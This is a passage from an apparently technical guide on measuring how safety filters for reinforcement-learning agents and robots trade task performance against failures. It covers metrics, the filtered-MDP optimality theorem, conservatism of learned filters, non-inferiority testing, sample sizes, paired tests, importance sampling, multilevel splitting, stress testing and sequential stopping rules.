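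### Measures of task performance

The return is the total reward in an episode.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Return retained | Return with the filter divided by return without it |
| Task success without failure | Share of episodes in which the agent completes the task and no failure occurs |
| Intervention rate | Share of decisions in which the filter changes the proposed action |
| Share of safe actions refused | Share of the safe proposals that the filter changes |
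| Permissiveness | How much of the policy's behaviour the filter leaves unchanged |

Return retained, the return with a filter divided by the return without it, is easy to misread when returns are negative. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained with and without a filter that switches to a fallback controller near the edge of a safe region. The filter lowered the average return from 479 to 385 when the task was balancing a pole on a cart, and raised it from −155 to −124 when the task was controlling simulated blood glucose. Return retained is 0.80 for both tasks, even though the filter improved the return in the second.

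Even when rewards are positive, the zero point may be arbitrary. On the cart-pole task, the fallback controller alone earned 304, so although the filtered policy kept 80% of the learned policy's return, it kept only 46% of the learned policy's advantage over the fallback. Reporting the returns of the fallback controller, the learned policy and the filtered policy is safer.

Task success can also mislead if it includes runs with a failure. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that carries objects past a charged battery. A conductive object close to both terminals at once could short-circuit the battery, so they counted a failure when the object came within 20 mm of both. Without a filter, the arm completed its task in 44.8% of runs and had a failure in 26.9%. Some of the successful runs may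 have included a failure, so between 17.9% and 44.8% of runs succeeded without one. With one of the filters, the arm completed its task in 42.7% of runs and had a failure in 1.6%, so at least 41.1% of runs succeeded without a failure. That filter appears to lower task success by two percentage points, but it may have raised the share of runs that succeeded without a failure by as many as 25 points.

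Permissiveness depends only on the filter, whereas the intervention rate also depends on the policy. Heck and colleagues compare shields by the set of policies that each leaves unchanged. One shield is more permissive than another if it allows every policy the other allows and at least one more. Two shields may not be comparable, because each can allow a policy that the other does not.

### Why the intervention rate says little about the loss

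Suppose a delivery drone makes 1,000 decisions per flight, and its filter blocks only the last one, the landing at the customer's address. The intervention rate is 0.1%, but the drone delivers nothing.

A safety filter can also intervene often while the task still gets done. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), a pilot shares control with an automatic assistant that can develop faults. The filter was active for 67% to 100% of the time in the fault scenarios, yet tracking error stayed within 14% of the error the pilot made alone. In the worst scenario, the faulty assistant increased the error by 77% without the filter, but with the filter the error was 13% lower than the pilot's own.

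What the filter does when it intervenes can matter more than how often it does so. Cao, Song and colleagues tested four fallbacks with the same rule for when to intervene:

| Fallback | Task success | Runs with a failure | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Move away from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Make a small correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
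| Try a fixed list of corrections | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding still led to ten times as many interventions as moving away, probably because the arm stayed in place and the policy kept proposing the same blocked movement. With the small corrections, the arm could still do the task, but many failures remained. Cao, Song and colleagues suggest that these corrections kept the object near the edge of the danger zone.

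We can't even tell from an intervention rate whether the filter is set correctly. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a filter keeps a vehicle inside a corridor, using an assumed value for the tyres' grip. With the right value, the vehicle completed all 30 trials at every level of grip. As the assumed grip rose from the lowest to the highest value tested, the intervention rate fell steadily from 92% to 60%, but violations increased whether the assumed grip was too low or too high. At one level of grip, violations occurred in 40% of trials when the assumed value was 0.20 too low and in 43% when it was 0.20 too high. Assuming too little grip is the cautious error, but it caused failures because the filter's corrections were unsuitable for a vehicle with more grip.

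### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not reduce performance if the policy trains with a filter that blocks no more than it has to. Many researchers have assumed that filtering always reduces it.

They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the reward and the next state depend on the action the agent actually takes. To the learning algorithm, this filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process in which no action the policy proposes can cause a failure.

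Apart from technical conditions, the theorem has these premises:

- There is a set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever with certainty. Every training episode starts in this safe set.
- The transition probabilities, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The filter is perfect in the classical sense: it replaces only those actions that could take the agent out of the largest possible safe set, and it replaces all of them.
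- The policy runs with the same filter after training.

The agent then never fails, even during training. Any learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered environment, as long as its other conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. The best policy in the filtered environment earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

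The proof rests on a simple observation. Suppose an agent can step north, east, south or west, and only south leads into lava. The filter replaces south with north. A policy that chooses among four proposals is then really choosing among north, east and west, which are exactly the safe actions. The highest achievable discounted return V from a state s therefore satisfies the same equation in the filtered environment as for an agent restricted to safe actions:

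V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]

Here r is the reward. Because the discount factor γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best achievable return is the same in both cases. A policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

The theorem doesn't cover a filter added to a policy after training. Oh and colleagues note that such a policy may keep proposing unsafe actions and trigger repeated overrides. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid needless overrides.

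Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In one, a small car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated up to 100 steps of a fallback policy after each proposed action and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. Another used a learned estimate of how safe the situation was.

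Over five training runs per task, the look-ahead filter had no violations. The filter based on a learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Policies trained with either filter finished with returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods, and on the circle task the look-ahead filter had clearly higher returns than all the others.

These results support the theorem but don't fully test it. The fallback was learned, so it may have missed some safe ways out, which would make the filter stricter than a perfect one. The return of the best safe policy is also unknown, so the comparison is only with other learned policies. For the filter with the learned estimate, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, which biases the results in that filter's favor.

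Learning can also stall long before it reaches the limit that the theorem describes. Cao, Zhao and colleagues point out that when a filter replaces many different proposals with the same action, the proposals all have the same result, so the policy gets little information about how to improve. In one test, the fallback pulled a cart towards the centre of its track while the task was to hold it at the centre, or 10 or 20 cm away. For the two off-centre targets, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and performance suffered. Smoothly blending the policy's action with the fallback's, with more weight on the fallback as danger increased, avoided the problem. Such stalling is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the learning algorithm converges.

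### What survives when failure is only made less likely

The first premise fails in intensive care, where some patients may die even under the safest policy. The theorem then gives no guarantee.

Even where the theorem applies, "no loss" means no loss compared with the best policy that never fails. The delivery drone in the first section earned less when its shield permitted no risk than when it permitted a little, and the theorem doesn't rule out that kind of loss.

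When the permitted failure probability is above zero, the impossibility theorem in the previous section rules out a perfect filter in general. But if V_min is known exactly, the risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is still guaranteed to preserve the best return that any policy within that limit can earn.

If the shield has only an upper bound on V_min, the return approaches the best possible as the bound gets tighter, as long as some policy has a failure probability strictly below the limit. No policy meets this condition when the limit equals the lowest achievable failure probability.

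In the experiments, the shielded agent earned close to the maximum reward in four grid worlds. In two of these, the direct route to the goal led through lava, and the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one that took that route. In a fifth task, the agent had to keep a data buffer from running empty, but the safety limit restricted how often it could use the fast setting. The shielded agent improved at this task but never reached the maximum reward, because safety and performance conflicted.

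### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A perfect filter blocks no safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how far some learned filters fall short of this. A world model is a neural network that compresses observations, such as camera images, into a short list of numbers called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change. A filter that works from the latent cannot account for an obstacle that the compression has discarded.

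In their test, a planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze towards a goal. A block sat at a random place in the maze and was visible only in the camera image. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking that followed.

The filters gave each action a danger score and refused those above a threshold. To compare the filters fairly, Mootz and colleagues set each threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of hazardous actions. They took one hazardous action from each of 598 held-out episodes, ranked them by score and put the threshold at the 11th lowest. A new hazardous action drawn in the same way then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold. They then counted how many safe actions in separate test data each filter would refuse.

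| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Stopped short of the goal | Episodes with a contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| Exact positions from the simulator | 26% | 74% | 22% | 3% |
| World model's latent | 30% | 39% | 61% | 4% |
| Latent of a world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| Latent of a separate network trained only on safety labels | 16% | 72% | 22% | 7% |

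The middle columns cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and the last column covers all 150. The filter with the fewest contacts stopped the ball in 68% of episodes. The separate network allowed a few more contacts, but the ball reached the goal as often as with no filter. It mostly turned collisions into stops. In the 109 episodes, collisions fell from 28% with no filter to 6%, and the share that stopped short rose by the same amount.

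The 2% figure is an average over all hazardous actions, most of which involved walls. The filter on the ordinary world model did worse on hazards caused by the block, accepting 15% of them, compared with 3% for the separate network's filter. Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model gave the same result in both scenes of every pair, while the separate network's filter got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

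Refusals depended on the quality of the classifier as well as on missing information, since the filter with exact positions refused more safe actions than the separate network's filter did. Mootz and colleagues isolate the effect of the latent by grouping similar latents and actions into cells and counting the safe actions that share a cell with a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these to avoid accepting any hazard in the data. They made up 96–97% of safe actions for the ordinary world model and 44–46% for the separate network. These percentages depend on the size of the cells, and the actual filters refused far fewer safe actions because they could make finer distinctions.

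These results all come from one maze. The refusal rates are also for random actions, and a planner proposes different ones, so the 2% bound may not hold with a planner. In the runs with the planner, the separate network used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions in the test data.

### Reporting the trade-off as a curve

Most filters have a setting for strictness, and a comparison at one setting can mislead. Mootz and colleagues repeated their count with other thresholds:

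| Hazardous actions accepted | Safe actions refused, world model's latent | Safe actions refused, separate network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

The separate network is much better when hazards must be rare, but no better when a rate of one in five is acceptable. Cao, Song and colleagues found a larger distortion when they compared two rules for keeping objects away from a battery. With the same 5 mm margin, failures occurred in 31% of runs under one rule and 8% under the other. With a suitable margin for each rule, both had failures in 1.6% of runs, and task success was nearly equal.

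A developer should therefore run the filter at several levels of strictness and plot task performance against failure probability. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) formally requires that a stricter filter in such a series never leave a smaller safety margin, whatever action the policy proposes. Cao, Zhao and colleagues varied the strictness of their smooth filter from 0, the most permissive setting, to 1, where the fallback has full control. The table shows the average over five training runs.

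| Strictness | Walking robot: return | Walking robot: violations | Cart-pole: return | Cart-pole: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,485 | 1.0 | 478 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2,550 | 0.6 | 477 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2,015 | 0 | 475 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1,479 | 0 | 469 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,417 | 0 | 304 | 0 |

For the walking robot, only the first three settings are worth choosing between, because the last two reduce return without reducing violations. The robot's returns varied widely between runs, so the exact shape of its curve is uncertain. For the cart-pole, stricter settings did not improve safety.

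Each point on the curve needs new runs, because replaying an old log with a different threshold shows how often the filter would have intervened but not what the agent would have done next. *TRACE* (2026), which studies robots that follow a moving target, ran new tests at five thresholds. As interventions fell from 3.0% to 0.8% of steps, the collision rate stayed between 12% and 13%, except at the middle threshold, where it was 9.8%. The researchers had chosen that threshold using tuning data, and they acknowledge that the full benefit is specific to it. Reporting only that result would have made the method look more reliable than it is.

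It is tempting to reduce the curve to one number, such as task success minus a weight w times the failure probability. The battery results show how much then depends on w:

| Fallback | Score with w = 0.1 | Score with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Hold still | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Move away from the terminals | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Make a small correction | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Try a fixed list of corrections | 0.48 | 0.28 |

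With a weight w of 0.1, the list of corrections scores best, although it leaves failures in 22% of runs. Moving away scores higher than the list once w exceeds 0.36, which means judging a near short circuit to be worse than losing about a third of a completed task. A published score does not show that judgement. Moving away scores higher than holding still whatever the value of w, because it gave more success and fewer failures.

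### Showing that performance is preserved

Once a developer has chosen a setting, the remaining task is to show that the filter lowers failures without an important loss of performance. For this, evaluators can borrow the non-inferiority margin from clinical trials. It is the largest loss of performance that they accept in advance as unimportant. A filter then has to pass two tests:

1. The whole 95% confidence interval for the change in failure probability lies below zero.
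2. The whole 95% confidence interval for the change in task performance lies above minus the margin.

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 independent episodes with the filter and 1,000 without it.

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 6% | 3% | −3 | −4.8 to −1.2 |
| Task success without failure | 80% | 79% | −1 | −4.5 to +2.5 |

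The filter passes the first test. It also passes the second if the margin is 5 points, because the data rule out a loss that large. It fails the second test if the margin is 3 points, even though the observed loss is only 1 point. A later section describes a patient trial that used this kind of two-part criterion.

Many papers instead report "no significant difference" in performance. This means only that the data are compatible with no loss, and they may be equally compatible with a large one. With 100 episodes in each group and the same success rates, the difference would not be significant, but the true loss could be as large as 12 points. A careless developer could get this result by running a small test. A non-inferiority test gives developers a reason to run more episodes, because a filter tested on too few will fail.

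Cao, Song and colleagues say the drops in task success with their three main filters were not statistically significant, based on 192 matched episodes per comparison. With one filter, success fell from 44.8% to 42.7%. If the episodes had been independent, the true loss could have been as large as 12 points. Matching usually narrows this range, but a non-significant result alone doesn't show that the loss was small. The same caution applies to the maze, where the ball reached the goal in 72% of 109 episodes both with the separate network's filter and without any filter.

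A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 100,000 episodes in each group, a fall in the success rate from 80% to 79% would be significant, with a confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.4 points. The filter would still pass if the margin allowed a drop of up to 3 points.

The margin should be smaller than the learned policy's advantage over the fallback. If the policy succeeds in 80% of episodes and the fallback alone in 76%, a filter that replaced every action with the fallback's could pass with a margin of 5 points, because the success rate would drop by only 4.

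## How many trials a claim of fewer failures needs

If a filtered policy completes 300 simulated runs without a failure, its true failure probability could still be nearly 1%. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. A model checker can compute the failure probability exactly if the model is small enough. Otherwise, evaluators have to estimate it from a limited number of runs, and the better the filter, the fewer failures there are to count.

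### Intervals for small counts

As with independent steps, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the failure probability per run. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 300 clean runs the bound is 0.99%, which only just excludes a failure rate of 1% but not one of 0.9%. Excluding a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The usual 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, which raises the bound to 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 runs, so 300 clean runs would not exclude a 1% rate.

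The exact binomial interval extends this reasoning to counts above zero. For three failures in 1,000 runs, the upper end of the interval is the failure rate at which three or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which three or more would have that same chance.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Estimated rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
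| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.48% to 1.83% |
| 30 | 3% | 2.03% to 4.26% |

Three failures in 1,000 runs without a filter and none in 1,000 runs with it are weak evidence that the filter works. If the filter did nothing, three failures would all occur in the unfiltered runs one time in eight.

### Telling 2% from 1%

Before a test, evaluators can work out how many runs they need to detect a given improvement. They usually ask for 80% power, meaning that if the improvement is real, the test will find a significant difference 80% of the time. For failure probabilities p₁ without the filter and p₂ with it, the number of runs in each group is roughly

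n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.85 · (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs in each group.

| Without the filter | With the filter | Runs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 6% | 3% | 750 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
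| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 235,000 |

Showing that a filter halves failures takes ten times as many runs when failures are ten times rarer. With 300 runs in each group, a test would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%.

### Using paired runs

Paired runs can reduce this number. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the filter prevented 40 failures and induced 10. In the other 950 pairs, both runs ended the same way, so they don't favour either side. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 50 pairs with different outcomes. If the filter made no difference to the failure rate, each of these pairs would be equally likely to be a prevented or an induced failure, like heads or tails in a coin toss. The test statistic is

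z = (40 − 10) / √(40 + 10) = 4.24

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would split this unevenly about once in 40,000 attempts. Pairing also narrows the 95% interval for the fall in failures from 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, for independent groups, to 1.6 to 4.4.

The four-to-one ratio is not enough by itself. With eight failures prevented and two induced, the result would not be significant.

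For small counts, the version of the test matters. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities of the observed split and all more extreme ones, while the "mid-p" version counts only half the probability of the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios where there was no true difference. The exact test was too cautious, with a false-positive rate barely above 3% even for 100 pairs, while the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. They also reanalysed a study of 161 myeloma patients, in which 16 gained a complete response after further therapy and 6 lost theirs. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p test 0.035, so only the mid-p result was below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. An evaluator should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

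*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot system that works much like a filter. When a learned risk score passes a threshold, control moves from the ordinary policy to a specialist trained on risky situations. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the system prevented 19 failures and caused eight others. The mid-p test gives a p-value of 0.036. But the episodes came from 50 tasks, with 20 episodes each. If most of the 27 changed outcomes came from a few tasks, the evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests.

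### What counts as one trial

All these calculations assume independent trials, and what counts as a trial depends on the claim. A claim about one finished policy needs new episodes with that policy. A claim about a training method needs newly trained policies, and a claim about patients in general needs new patients.

Suppose a developer trains five policies with the same method but different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the random choices made during training. The developer tests each policy in 1,000 runs and finds 5, 10, 15, 25 and 45 failures. The average failure rate is 2%. If we treat all 5,000 runs as independent, the 95% interval is 1.6% to 2.4%. If we treat each policy's rate as one observation, the interval is about 0% to 4%. Only the wider interval is relevant to someone who will train a new policy, and even a million more runs of the same five policies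 would hardly narrow it.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty in the final score depends on the number of seeds. They trained eight reinforcement learning algorithms, seven of them designed for safety, on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. The 95% interval for the final score averaged ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to agree.

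They settled on ten seeds for most experiments because the intervals narrowed only slowly after five. But a narrow interval can still miss the true value. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, checked how often a common type of interval contained the true value, and concluded that such intervals need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task to be trustworthy. Few researchers can run that many. With fewer seeds, it is sensible to show each policy's result separately, so readers can see whether one bad policy produced most of the failures.

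Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds in advance. The calculation is like the one for runs, but uses the variation between trained policies. In the invented example, the policies' failure rates have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so detecting a difference of 1 point between two training methods would take about 40 policies per method. A filter added after training can need far fewer, because evaluators can test each policy with and without it. The number needed then depends on how much the filter's effect varies between policies.

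The same problem arises with patients. Suppose nine patients contribute 100 days each, and outcomes on different days for the same patient have a correlation ρ of 0.3. For k patients with m days each, the equivalent number of independent days is

k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

This gives 29 rather than 900. With 1,000 days per patient, it would be only 30. If none of the nine patients has a failure, the one-sided upper bound on the share of patients who would have one in the same period is 28%.

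### Resampling at each level

When data have several levels, evaluators can estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated samples from the data they already have. Suppose they trained policies from ten seeds and tested each on the same 50 simulated patients, with 20 paired episodes per patient. The procedure is:

1. Draw ten seeds at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
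2. Draw 50 patients in the same way, and use this list for every seed drawn in step 1.
3. For each seed and patient drawn, draw 20 episodes with replacement. Keep the filtered and unfiltered runs of each episode together.
4. Calculate the difference in failure rates.
5. Repeat these steps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

An evaluator should skip step 1 if the claim covers only these ten policies, and step 2 if it covers only these 50 patients. A common mistake is to resample all 10,000 episodes individually, as if each came from a new policy and a new patient.

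In a test on a real robot, He and colleagues resampled whole trials 100,000 times, keeping the results of different policies on the same scene together. This suited a comparison of the finished policies. As they acknowledge, it leaves out the uncertainty in the learned risk score and the choice of threshold. They also did not test how much the results would change with new training seeds.

Bootstrapping doesn't work when no failures were observed, because every resample then has none and the confidence interval runs from zero to zero. It also understates the uncertainty when there are only a few seeds or patients.

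### Estimating rare failure rates

In simulations by He and colleagues, a four-legged robot failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs over rough ground. At that rate, observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 ordinary runs. Evaluators can reduce this number by concentrating on dangerous situations, but some methods for doing so find failures without estimating how common they are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting estimate the probability, while adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure.

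Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in 0.1% of runs and leads to a failure 20% of the time, so the failure rate is 0.02%. In 10,000 ordinary runs we would expect two failures. Instead, an evaluator can:

1. Raise the probability of a fault to 50%, which produces about 1,000 failures in 10,000 runs.
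2. Give each failure a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator. For a run with a fault, this is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.
3. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of runs: 1,000 · 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.02%.

The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need over five million runs for the same precision.

The method becomes unreliable when the altered simulator doesn't make an important type of failure more common. Suppose 0.01% of runs without a fault fail for some other reason, so the true rate is 0.03%. Each of these failures has a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of the others. In 10,000 altered runs, there is a 61% chance that no such failure occurs, and the estimate is then about 0.02%. If one occurs, the estimate rises to 0.04%. In most tests, the result would therefore look very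 precise but miss a third of the risk.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies language models, calls this problem under-coverage. If the altered simulator can never produce the neglected failures, even unlimited runs will not reveal them. Drawing a fixed share of the runs from the unaltered simulator partly guards against this problem. If half the runs are unaltered, no weight can exceed 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to obtain an upper bound on the failure probability with a stated confidence.

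Long episodes are especially difficult because the weight is a product over every step. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write it as

w = Π d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

Here xₜ is the random disturbance at step t (such as a gust of wind), sₜ is the state, d is the disturbance's real probability and q is its altered probability. Suppose the real probability is 10% at each step and an evaluator doubles it. After 100 steps the weights vary so much that 10,000 runs are only about as informative as 23 equally weighted ones.

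Delecki and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the altered probabilities depend on the state. Their method learned to push a balancing pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning. On four simulated systems, the method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than ordinary simulation or the other importance sampling methods they tried.

A low effective number of runs, (Σw)² / Σw², shows that a few weights dominate. He et al. ran 50 trials in which a real robot arm had to put a banana on a plate, and chose risky positions more often. The effective number of runs was 12.4. They estimated a failure rate of 11.2% for the original policy, with a 95% interval of 6.2% to 16.7%, and 3.7% for the combined system, with an interval of 1.3% to 6.6%.

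Unweighted counts can be very misleading. In 119,920 matched runs with the four-legged robot, the combined system prevented 681 failures and caused 335, an unweighted fall of 0.29 percentage points in the failure rate. The weighted rate fell by only 0.021 points, from 0.036% to 0.015%, because the test contained far more dangerous ground than the robot would normally meet. McNemar's test on the unweighted counts would therefore compare failure rates on that artificial mixture of terrain.

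### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities alone and restarts runs that have come close to failure. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes the version with fixed levels. For a drone that must not hit a wall, the levels could be distances of 4, 2 and 1 metres, followed by contact:

1. Simulate 10,000 flights and save the full state of the simulator whenever a drone first comes within 4 metres of the wall. Suppose 10% of flights do.
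2. Start 10,000 new flights from the saved states, with fresh random numbers, and save those that come within 2 metres.
3. Continue in the same way for 1 metre and for contact.
4. Multiply the shares that reached each next level. If each is 10%, the collision probability is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

This takes 40,000 flights, most of them shortened, and produces about 1,000 collisions. The same number of ordinary flights would produce about four.

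The 1,000 collisions are not independent, because many restarted flights share the same beginning. To measure the uncertainty, an evaluator should repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the estimates. The procedure also requires a simulator that can save and reload its state.

The results depend on a good measure of progress towards failure. Distance to the wall works if drones drift gradually into it, but works badly if most collisions follow a sudden motor fault far from the wall, since the method would mostly simulate drones that are close to the wall but flying normally. Adaptive versions choose the levels during the simulation but still need such a measure, which *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) calls a score function.

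### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing trains a second learning agent to make the system fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) let this agent choose the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor errors or the movements of other aircraft. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances lower its total reward more. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent learns to look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

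Finding a failure through search doesn't show how often failures occur. A single likely path to failure may account for nearly all the risk, or millions of less likely paths may together pose a much greater risk. Finding no failure doesn't prove safety either, because the search may have missed one.

The method can still help developers find induced failures. Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the agent for disturbances that made one system fail but not the other. They used this to look for near-collisions that occurred with prototypes of ACAS X (the family that includes ACAS Xa) but not with TCAS. Developers could use the same search to compare a policy with and without its filter.

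Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that the vehicle could not have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures. A filter's developers need such a correction because they cannot learn how to improve the filter from an unavoidable crash.

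### Stopping early without cheating

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the difference is significant makes a false positive more likely. If the filter has no effect, an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated at ten evenly spaced points, will give a significant difference at least once about 19% of the time. Adding runs after a disappointing result causes the same problem.

Sequential tests allow evaluators to check the results repeatedly while keeping the total error rate at 5%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The evaluator first fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials. STEP then divides the permitted error equally among the trials, much as some shields divide a risk budget among steps, and calculates in advance which results would justify stopping after each trial.

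STEP needs far fewer trials when the two success rates are far apart. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each on a real robot. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. Two policies for putting a carrot on a plate had success rates of 68% and 76%, and 100 trials of each were not enough for a decision.

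With STEP, the evaluator has to choose a maximum number of trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe N-SCORE, a test that remains valid however long it continues. It keeps a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the evidence by

1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old systems, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen using only earlier results. If the new system is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare an improvement when it reaches 20.

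Suppose we score a run 0 if it has a failure and 1 if it doesn't, and keep ξ at 0.5. A prevented failure then multiplies the evidence by 1.5, an induced failure halves it, and a pair with equal outcomes leaves it unchanged. Eight prevented failures in a row would be enough to stop. If the 1,000 pairs included 40 prevented failures and 10 induced ones, the evidence would typically reach 20 after about 320 pairs.

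This flexibility can require more trials. In a simulated block-stacking task, STEP needed 225 trials of each policy to distinguish success rates of 0% and 3%, compared with 329 for an older test that, like N-SCORE, needs no maximum. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate improvements, because a test is more likely to stop during a lucky streak. Evaluators who need an accurate failure rate should continue to a planned number of runs.

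### Choosing the threshold on separate data

Reporting only the best setting can make a useless adjustment look valuable. Suppose a developer tries 20 thresholds for a filter, all with a true failure rate of 3%, and tests each in 1,000 separate runs. By chance, the lowest observed failure rate will typically be about 2%. In a fresh test, that threshold would fail about 3% of the time.

Developers can avoid this by choosing the threshold with one set of runs and testing it, unchanged, on another. If the claim is about new patients, the second set needs different patients, not just different days from the same patients. For the four-legged robot, He and colleagues chose the threshold on separate validation runs. In the final test, the new threshold cut the failure rate from 2.4 to 1.5 per 10,000 runs without further training. For some of their other results, they used the test results to pick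 the lowest failure rate from several rounds of training, and they acknowledge that these rates may be too optimistic.

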